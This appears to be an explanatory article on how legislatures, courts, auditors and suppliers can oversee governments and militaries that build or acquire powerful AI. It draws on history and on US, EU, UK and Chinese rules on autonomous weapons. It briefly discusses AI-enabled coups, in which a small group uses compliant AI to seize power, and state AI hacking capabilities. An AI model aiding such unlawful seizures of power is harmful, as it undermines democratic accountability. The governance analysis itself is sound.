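# Who guards the guardians: overseeing governments and militaries that develop powerful AI

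## What the question means and to whom it applies

Governments write the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and also use it themselves, which raises a question political writers have long asked: who guards the guardians? A state AI programme is AI that a government builds, buys or gets privileged access to for its own military, intelligence, policing or administrative use. An overseer is a person or body assigned to examine such a programme from outside its chain of command. The state can in principle inspect and punish a company that runs a risky AI system. But when the state runs the system, the inspector often works for the same government and may answer to the officials whose conduct is in doubt.

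### From Juvenal to Madison

The question is a translation of *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, a Latin phrase from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman poem about unfaithful wives. Juvenal repeats the advice of old friends to lock the door and keep one's wife indoors, then asks who will guard the guards, since a clever wife will start with them. In 1899 E. O. Winstedt, an Oxford undergraduate, found a manuscript with a longer version of the passage, in which the guards keep quiet in return for sexual favours, which make them party to the offence. Scholars still dispute which of these lines Juvenal wrote.

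Later writers applied the phrase to government rather than marital fidelity. John Stuart Mill quoted it in his 1861 book on representative government. According to Wikipedia's *Satire VI*, the Tower Commission used it as an epigraph to its 1987 report on the White House's secret arms sales to Iran. Political writers usually leave out the bribe that explains why the guards fail. The person they watch has something to offer them, and once they have taken it, exposure would ruin them too. A legislator who approves a secret programme is in a similar position if it later goes wrong.

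The phrase comes from Juvenal, though people often credit it to Plato, who lived some five centuries earlier and came closer to the opposite view. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the guardians, the class that protects his ideal city, must never get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The remark is about sobriety and is too narrow to support a whole theory of government, but it fits the rest of the dialogue. Socrates wants to test future guardians from childhood with hardship, fear and pleasure, and to keep only those who can guard themselves. Modern states do something similar when they vet intelligence officers and train soldiers in the laws of war. Vetting keeps some dangerous people out, but somebody has to do the vetting, and a person who was trustworthy when vetted may not be so decades later with far more power.

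Madison put much less trust in character in *Federalist, no. 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He reasoned that because men are not angels, the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He thought elections were the main control, but that experience had shown the need for further precautions. He wanted to divide power among branches and give the people in each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This required that the members of one branch have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they not depend on another branch for their pay. Madison allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, because permanent tenure would soon free them from any sense of obligation to whoever appointed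 them.

Madison assumed that in a republic the legislature is necessarily the strongest branch, so he proposed to split it in two and thought the executive might need strengthening. That assumption fits secret military work badly, because in intelligence and defence the executive holds the information and employs the experts, and a legislature often knows only what the executive tells it.

All three writers are dealing with a regress. If an official needs a guard because power tempts people to abuse it, then the guard, who now has power over the official, also needs a guard, and so on without end. Plato ends the regress with a guard whose character makes further guarding unnecessary. Madison has the guards watch one another. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the same problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture. Mutual oversight works only while the guards stay independent. Suppose each of three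 overseers would go along with an abuse one time in ten. If they decide independently, all three go along one time in a thousand. If they owe their jobs to the same official and follow the same lead, all three go along one time in ten, which is no better than having a single overseer.

### Accountability

"Accountability" can mean almost anything good in public life, so it needs a narrow definition. In 2007 the public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever receives the account: a parliament, a court, an auditor. It has three parts:

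- **Information.** The actor has a duty to report what it did and to give reasons.
- **Judgment.** The forum can ask questions and decide whether the conduct was acceptable.
- **Consequences.** The actor may suffer, or benefit, as a result.

Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or audit office usually cannot force an agency to change, but it can give its findings to a parliament that can. Openness alone does not meet the definition, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes after. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who adds that somebody has to build the capacity to impose sanctions before anyone can use it.

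The three parts make it easier to see what a particular arrangement lacks. A defence ministry that publishes ethical principles for AI has given some information, but not to any particular forum. A committee that hears a secret briefing can judge the programme, but it cannot impose consequences if it has no control over the programme's budget or staff. A court with ample power to punish still cannot judge if the government withholds the facts.

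### Three ways a state comes to have AI

Some states build their own AI models. As of June 2026, India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a state body, was planning a language model for cyber defence, according to Indian Defence News' *India’s DRDO Develops Indigenous AI For Cyber Defence And Military Security* (2026). The model would have 30 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It would look for flaws in software, write code to prove that an attacker could exploit them, and suggest repairs. The DRDO intends to keep the model, its training data and the logs of its use on military networks with no outside connection. This is a sensible protection against spies and sabotage, but it would also leave every record of the model's behaviour with the DRDO, the organisation an overseer would need to examine.

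Other programmes come from companies. In October 2026 Sarvam, an AI firm in Bengaluru, signed a five-year memorandum with the joint headquarters of India's army, navy and air force. Sarvam will develop systems for training and decision support, with target acquisition among the priorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities*. The company says that humans will keep oversight of operational decisions. The memorandum sets up later projects and is not itself a purchase. The United States has already used company-made AI in war. Its strikes on Iran relied partly on systems from firms such as Palantir, according to The Indian Express' *After Iran, Ukraine conflicts*. When a company supplies the system, at least one party outside the government knows how it works and can object to how officials use it. Indian officials told The Indian Express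 that they want domestic models to avoid depending on outsiders, but this would also remove any restraint that foreign suppliers might have exercised.

A state can also get access to a model that a company has not released to the public. Anthropic, a US developer, limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wide release. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports, citing Axios, that one of the users is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to block Anthropic as a vendor. Britain's intelligence services also have access, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

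*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes a joint test in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. The official who disclosed this added that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. Government access to such models can end abruptly. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June 2026 amid the government's dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

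The United States also has a regular channel for early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testers need these versions to learn the most dangerous things a model can do, but this also gives the government something more dangerous than ordinary customers can buy.

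Building, buying and early access can overlap. Telegraph India's *Ukraine builds independent AI system with Google's Gemma open-weights* reports that Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar set out to develop a national model from Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights. They planned to train it first on Google's computers and then move it to Ukrainian data centres. After the move, Google would have little practical way to withdraw it.

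### Two failures to prevent

The question covers two kinds of failure. Officials may cut corners on safety standards that others must meet, or they may use AI to take or keep power unlawfully. The extreme case of the second is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI to do work that once needed many willing people.

A government or military can cut corners on AI safety without bad intent. A commander in a losing war, for example, may field a targeting tool before anyone has measured how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. An unlawful seizure of power is a graver abuse, but it could rely on AI that has passed every technical test, because a usurper would want a system that carries out each order accurately. An overseer who checks only for unreliable software, or only for coups, can therefore miss the other danger.

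Safety standards for AI usually cover testing, security, incident reporting and human command. Testing means measuring what a system can do and how it fails, both before use and when the system or its surroundings change. Security means protecting the model from theft, tampering and misuse by insiders. Incident reporting is a duty to tell a responsible body when a system causes harm or does something nobody intended, so that others can avoid the same mistake. Human command means that an identifiable person authorises serious actions, understands enough to refuse, and can stop the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs wholly on faith in an institution, without evidence that can be checked. This principle applies equally to ministries and companies.

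Companies' obligations vary from country to country, so a government that only matches what its companies must do may not be doing much. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of oversight that stops short of licensing. The order does not provide for anyone outside the executive branch to examine how agencies use the models they receive.

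### What sets the state apart

Like a company, a government can skip tests and hide bad results. Unlike a company, it can also repeal the law that forbids this, use armed force to get its way, and make it a crime to reveal the evidence, within whatever limits its constitution sets and its officials respect. Under the June order, the director of the NSA, an agency that itself uses frontier models, decides which models the testing framework covers, with the help of a classified benchmark. As is standard for such orders, it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August and had still not published it on September 10. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working out secret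 safety measures with the companies while lawmakers attacked the approach as ad hoc. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, but publication might also embarrass the officials who decide what to keep secret.

### Who could do the overseeing

Legislatures can pass laws, withhold money and summon officials, and some have intelligence committees whose members are cleared overseers, meaning they may lawfully see classified material. Courts can order an agency to stop, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case and the judges can see enough to decide it. Inspectors and auditors can examine records and systems from inside the government, provided the officials they examine cannot dismiss them. Suppliers can refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon then designated the company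 a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Other states have a strong interest in a rival's military AI and can bargain over it, but they see little beyond what the rival shows them or their spies discover. The public can vote officials out or protest, but only over what it knows. It learned of the Mythos test on classified systems from a senator's passing remark at a banking committee hearing and from an anonymous official.

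## Why a government's promise to restrain itself is hard to rely on

Others often cannot rely on a government's promise to follow its own AI rules, even when the officials who make it are sincere, because the government may later gain by breaking the promise and nobody can force it to comply. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. Overseers would have much less to do if such promises were reliable.

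Suppose a minister wants a company's best model for the intelligence service. The company and the public fear mass surveillance, so the minister promises that analysts will search citizens' messages only with a warrant, and the company hands over the model. A year later, somebody in the ministry is leaking documents to the press, and a search without a warrant might find the source in an afternoon. The minister already has the model and now has a reason to break the promise. The company and the public can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the start. An honest minister faces the same doubt, because outsiders cannot easily tell honest ministers from dishonest ones.

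### When a promise holds

A simple inequality describes the temptation. Let G be what an official gains by breaking a promise, p the chance of being caught, and S the cost to the official if caught. An official who only weighs gains against costs will keep the promise only if

p × S ≥ G

The left side is the expected cost of breaking the promise. If the gain G is 10, the chance of being caught p is 0.5 and the penalty S is 30, the expected cost is 15, which exceeds the gain, and the promise holds. Suppose AI doubles the gain to 20, because a few analysts with a model can read as much as a building full of staff once did, and secrecy cuts the chance of being caught to 0.2. The expected cost falls to 6 against a gain of 20, and the promise fails. The smallest penalty that works is G divided by p, so S would have to rise from 30 to 100 to make the promise hold again. Either change alone would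 break the promise, since the expected cost would be 15 against a gain of 20 if only the gain doubled, and 6 against a gain of 10 if only secrecy increased.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality also leaves out the many officials who keep their word out of conscience or habit and never do the calculation. It also leaves out officials' dependence on their staff. If lawyers and technicians refuse to carry out an unlawful order, the official may never get G.

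Another difficulty is that the penalty, S, is not always fixed in advance, because the violation itself can reduce it. For example, a minister could use surveillance to blackmail the committee that would investigate that surveillance. The inequality therefore fits a ministry that skips safety tests better than it fits a coup, whose leaders expect to be punished only if they fail.

### How the English crown became a safe borrower

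Governments have sometimes made their promises believable. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast studied loans to the English crown before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. A royal loan is a clear case of the commitment problem, because once the king has the money he may prefer to keep it.

The early Stuart kings often broke their promises. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and forced the lenders to renew the loan each year until 1628, when they finally got their money. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. The courts gave limited protection, because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them, and the Star Chamber,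 a royal court, could reverse judgments that went against him.

A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, and in simple models this concern for reputation can be enough to make him do so. North and Weingast argue that it fails when it matters most, because a ruler fighting for survival cares much less about the loans he might want in ten years. In the first example's inequality, if a frightened official gives a future penalty only half its weight, the expected penalty counts as 7.5 instead of 15. That is less than the gain of 10, although neither the chance of being caught nor the penalty itself has changed.

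After 1688 only Parliament could authorise new taxes, and it soon won the right to audit how the crown spent them. Judges now kept their posts during good behaviour, so a king could no longer dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. The audit raised p, the chance that a broken promise would be detected. The penalty, S, was already high, since opponents of the crown had dethroned Charles I and James II within living memory and could plausibly do it again. Parliament also reduced G, the gain from breaking a promise, by voting William enough tax revenue to fight France, so he had less reason to seize anything. An overseer can make a promise safer by reducing the motive to break it as well as by threatening punishment.

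Lenders responded to the change. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 per cent of national output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders probably came to see the loans as safer, since they lent far more and accepted lower rates. This took time, as they were still charging 14 per cent five years after the Revolution.

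An earlier attempt to restrain the crown had failed. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a court the crown had abused, in 1641. But after the monarchy returned in 1660, the later Stuarts shut out much of the opposition by issuing new charters to the towns that elected members of Parliament. In the mid-1680s the towns with new charters elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party opposed to the king. Abolishing the court had done little good while the king could still choose the people who were supposed to hold him to account.

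Parliament could have abused its power too, and its motives were no better than the king's. North and Weingast give several reasons why it did not, including that Parliament could fund only what the crown had proposed and that the courts were independent of both. Madison gave a similar answer to the problem that every guard needs another guard.

### How far the English case carries over to AI

When a king defaulted on a debt, the lender knew because the payment did not arrive, so the probability of detection was close to one without any special effort. With a secret AI programme, somebody has to build the means of detection first. A citizen usually does not notice that a model has searched their messages, and a soldier may not know that the ministry skipped a test on the system beside him.

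The English creditors also had a voice in Parliament, which represented people with property and could punish the king. Civilians in a foreign war zone have no vote in the legislature that oversees the targeting software, and people singled out by a domestic surveillance programme may have little support there. A legislature is a less dependable guard when the harm falls on people outside its electorate.

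The largest difference is that most modern governments have a standing army. England's king had none to crush the first uprising, and North and Weingast think the crown would probably have won if he had. Royal promises were believable because the king could be removed. That threat depends on soldiers refusing to fight to keep an unlawful ruler in office, and AI could reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs.

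The historical evidence is limited because it concerns one country, at a time when new financial instruments and a long war were also changing how governments borrowed. North and Weingast accept that nobody can reconstruct what would have happened if the Stuart monarchy had survived. Their strongest evidence is the speed of the change, which is hard to explain by slow economic growth. The lesson for AI is that promises become more believable when someone outside the executive can see a breach and controls something the executive needs.

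### A force strong enough to protect is strong enough to threaten

*Right or Wrong* (Feaver, 2025) describes the central problem of civil–military relations. A state needs armed forces strong enough to protect it from its enemies, but also obedient enough, and of the right size, not to become a threat themselves. Any employer has some trouble making sure staff do what they were hired to do, but a government has more trouble with its army because the army may be able to overpower it.

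The usual answer has been professionalism. Samuel Huntington, who shaped the field in the 1950s, argued that officers with a strong professional identity would leave politics to civilians. His main critics, who followed the sociologist Morris Janowitz, disagreed with him about much else but ultimately relied on professionalism too. Feaver has long doubted that this is enough. This answer relies mostly on the part of human conduct that the inequality leaves out, and it gives civilians little help if the officers' sense of duty weakens.

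AI that makes a force more capable makes both sides of the problem larger. It also exposes a gap in the question scholars usually ask, which is how civilians can get soldiers to obey. When the civilian leader gives the unlawful order, obedience makes matters worse, and a machine that carries out every order offers no protection.

Plans for a new military command show how much leverage a legislature still has. On September 30, 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and other weapons that need little human control, by October 2027. The president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress up to 60 days later, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and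 the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. In December the Pentagon planned to take proposals for those powers to Congress, where support looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress therefore has something the executive wants, as Parliament did in the 1690s, and could ask for safety conditions in return, although the president can set up the command without waiting for such a bargain.

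### What weakens self-restraint

Rivalry with other states makes restraint look risky. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security signed on June 5, President Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors built military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If a rival is pulling ahead, a safety test that delays a weapon by six months puts the country at a real disadvantage, and an overseer should take that seriously. But the agencies that want the weapon also supply much of the secret intelligence about the rival, so outsiders have trouble judging whether the danger justifies skipping the test.

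Emergencies have a similar effect over a shorter period. North and Weingast point to a long history of rulers breaking their agreements under the strain of major wars. An official who fears an attack next week worries little about an inquiry next year, and may reasonably expect it to be lenient. Officials are most likely to break rules written in calm conditions when they have the strongest reasons to use AI quickly and the least time to check it.

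Promises also tend to bind only the leader who made them. A successor gained nothing when the promise was made and can describe breaking it as a change of policy. Trump's memorandum replaced President Biden's, and a later president could likewise replace Trump's without a vote in Congress.

The memorandum contains promises of restraint. Trump forbids national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and he makes commanders and agency heads, who ultimately answer to him, responsible for compliance. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court, as with his executive order on frontier models, so a citizen who suspects unlawful surveillance would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, dismisses the assurances about civil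 liberties as lip service.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials separately assess the memorandum more favourably, but they too see a problem of trust. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, to make them credible commitments. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of much of the text but doubts that people will believe this White House means to carry it out. He reports a growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

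If that concern is justified, it weakens Nguyen's remedy. A statute is harder to undo than a memorandum because a president cannot repeal it alone. But it restrains officials only if they expect someone to discover and punish violations. A law that left the chance of discovery (p) and the penalty (S) unchanged would do more to change what the government promises than how officials behave.

### Elections, norms and self-interest

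Governments do not always break their word, and voters can remove the people who do or give their opponents the power to investigate them. In the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. They will take control of the defence committees in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee chairs from the opposing party have more reason to look for embarrassing facts about the president's AI programmes, which makes exposure more likely. Elections are still an imprecise check on military software, because people also vote on issues such as prices and healthcare.

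Professional norms can work even where voters see nothing, because the staff inside a programme carry them from one government to the next. Feaver, looking back over some thirty years of debate, stresses how much norms matter. Horowitz finds more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump memoranda, which is a small piece of evidence for this. The two administrations were hostile to each other and free to write what they liked, yet both made human commanders responsible for the use of AI. But shared wording is easy to produce, and it is little evidence of what a commander will do under pressure.

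Governments also have a self-interested reason to adopt some safety standards. An army does not want drones that attack its own troops, and Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. This motive is strongest where the state would suffer from a failure. It gives much less protection to a person whom an algorithm wrongly places on a watch list, and it does not stop officials from using a reliable system unlawfully.

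The United States once restrained itself much more than its immediate interests seemed to require. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other states to agree, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. No later president is known to have restarted the programme.

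One explanation is that he gave up something of little value. The programme had only just succeeded after 25 years of work, but even working germ weapons could add little to the US arsenal. Germs act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side, and the administration itself called them unpredictable. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. G was therefore probably small, and the promise could hold even with modest penalties. Jonathan Tucker of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, who examined how the administration reached its decision, found that it had unintended consequences. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme in the years that followed.

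Even this promise needed an outside check. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin, contrary to the president's order. The toxin had stayed hidden from Congress for about five years.

Unlike germ weapons, most military and intelligence uses of AI offer gains that officials expect to be large, and those gains grow as models improve. The closest parallel to giving up germ weapons may be a promise never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons on its own, since few commanders would want such a system anyway. A promise not to search citizens' private messages is much harder to keep, because each new model makes the search cheaper and more revealing.

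## Deciding which rules bind the state's own AI

An overseer who cannot rely on a government's word needs a rule to hold the government to. The first step is to find out which rule applies to a programme and who can change it. A detailed statute may govern the police's use of face-recognition software, while an internal memo governs the army's use of the same software. If the person who runs the army's programme can also rewrite the memo, it protects people little better than a promise would.

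### What European law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers public bodies as well as companies. It bans some uses of AI and requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight for others, including many in policing and border control. Article 2(3) contains a national security exemption, which excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a contractor that builds a targeting tool for an army is also exempt.

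The word "exclusively" matters because many AI systems are dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes. The Act's preamble explains how the exemption should apply to them. A face-recognition system that a company sells only to an army is exempt. If the company also sells it for police work, the company must meet the Act's standards, although the army's own use stays exempt. If the army lends an exempt system to the police to watch a demonstration, the police use falls under the Act. If an intelligence service uses a civilian product to hunt for spies, that use is exempt even though the product is not.

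The exemption therefore depends on the purpose of each use, which the agency itself usually states. An interior ministry may be able to take its monitoring software out of the Act by calling a protest movement a threat to national security. A court could reject the label, but someone would first have to learn about the software and bring a case.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under its terms, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The national security clause is a little stricter, letting states exempt activities that protect their national security interests on the understanding that these activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The convention's explanatory report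 keeps dual-use systems in scope so far as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security.

### Are the exemptions justified?

Governments have serious reasons for these clauses. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a Union law on intelligence work might not survive a court challenge. The AI Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a database that is largely public, and an entry for a missile-defence system would help an enemy plan around it. Civilian regulators rarely have staff with the clearances and knowledge to judge a weapon. The Act's preamble also argues that international law is the better framework for lethal force, since armies must already obey the law of war.

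Most of these reasons support only a partial exemption. Secrecy is a reason to close a register to the public, as the AI Act already does for police and migration systems, but a tester with a security clearance can examine a weapon without publishing anything about it. The treaty limit binds the EU, but national parliaments can still pass their own laws. The law of war governs armed conflict and barely applies to an intelligence service that reads citizens' messages in its own country.

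Courts can enforce human rights law against intelligence services, but slowly. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation. The ruling came eight years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the documents that exposed the interception.

The need for speed is a stronger argument for an exemption, because an army under drone attack cannot wait for a regulator to review a system. But it supports an emergency waiver that soon expires rather than a permanent exemption, which would also cover systems that officials had years to check.

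### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon itself, which issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

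The directive does not define that phrase. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who finds that it does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. That could describe a commander who releases a drone over a trench for ten minutes or over a town for a week. Loose wording can be justified because a ship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for anyone to approve each shot. But without a stated level of judgment, an overseer has no standard for deciding whether a commander used too little.

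Even the term "autonomous weapon" is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what it means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. A 2026 Senate bill published by GovInfo would cover any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons that both select and engage targets, but the "or" in the bill means it could also cover a system that selects targets and leaves the firing to a soldier.

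The directive's procedure is clearer than its standard. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three, also from the Pentagon, must approve it again before troops use it. The Pentagon's deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

Congress has added reporting duties, which Basumallik and colleagues trace through three yearly defence laws. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The latest of these laws requires it to send the committees an unclassified notice of every waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon does not need Congress's consent for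 any of these decisions, and it could use a weapon in combat under a waiver for almost a month before the committees heard of it.

The directive may soon change. At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited adversaries' current capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran, and said he expected the policy to change more often. Frequent updates are reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but an overseer will then have to establish which version applied on the day of a strike.

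To illustrate the pace, Ernst cited the Pentagon's plan to raise spending on its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to about $55 billion in 2027, more than 240 times as much. The group may get far less. The administration sought $53.6 billion for drone production through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on December 5 the White House budget director acknowledged that a large defence reconciliation bill was probably no longer viable. Senate appropriators have proposed an additional $3 billion for the group. For now, a shortage of money may slow work on these weapons more than the directive does.

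### Memoranda and strategies

Presidential rules on AI have changed quickly too. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that prohibited certain uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum replaced it less than 20 months later.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had already taken a different approach in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, which leaves suppliers little room to add limits. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of AI security rules for contractors against the drawbacks of slowing down. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues still saw Hegseth's strategy as a preview of how the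 department would weigh them.

Internal rules can nonetheless be strict. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved instructions on AI-written software on August 31, 2026, and they took effect eight days later. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve any change that affects safety or security, and each team must record which models and versions it used. An auditor could verify compliance with each requirement, which nobody can do for a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment".

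### The bill that would turn the directive into law

Congress could settle some of this in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal year 2027 with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. The bill keeps the phrase about human judgment but adds requirements that help define it.

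Under these requirements, a human operator must be able to supervise the system, intervene and shut it down, and a fail-safe must allow manual control. The system must also record the data and logic it uses to select targets. If a drone hits an ambulance, the records could help an investigator learn whether the software misclassified it as an army truck or an officer entered the wrong coordinates. The Pentagon's test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

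The committee also wants a repository of incidents that includes unintended behaviour and near misses as well as failures. If a drone locks on to a friendly vehicle and loses its signal before firing, nobody is hurt, but the same fault could kill people next time.

The committee would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, so an AI system could still draw up the list of targets that a president has minutes to approve. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from several Democratic senators, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

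The House bill would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would identify, track, analyse and fix problems from development and purchase through daily operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk also reports that the bill contains a framework to speed up the deployment of AI models. An office that must deploy a model quickly has a reason to report few incidents with it, so it would be safer to give the two tasks to separate offices.

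Neither bill was law on December 5, 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. On July 14, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, which got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Greenberg Traurig reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. Both bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts one by then.

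Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) rates the bill as likely to become law, but adds that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign it. The main disputes it lists are over matters such as total spending, Iran and shipbuilding, not the AI rules. Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted AI text that came largely from a Democratic bill. The AI rules could still fail if an unrelated dispute stops the whole bill.

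### Britain and China

Britain also relies on internal rules. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean that a person watches in real time or only sets the system's limits beforehand, so the phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. In November 2024 the ministry turned its principles into mandatory instructions for staff, JSP 936, which also requires the main parts of the department to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry can amend these instructions without a vote in Parliament.

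China publishes diplomatic positions on military AI but much less about the rules its own forces follow. In a 2021 position paper, it called for weapons to remain under human control. In a 2022 paper for treaty talks on autonomous weapons, it defined an "unacceptable" weapon as one with five features: it is lethal, acts with no human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, as China seems to intend, then one that can be stopped after launch would be acceptable even if it had the other four.

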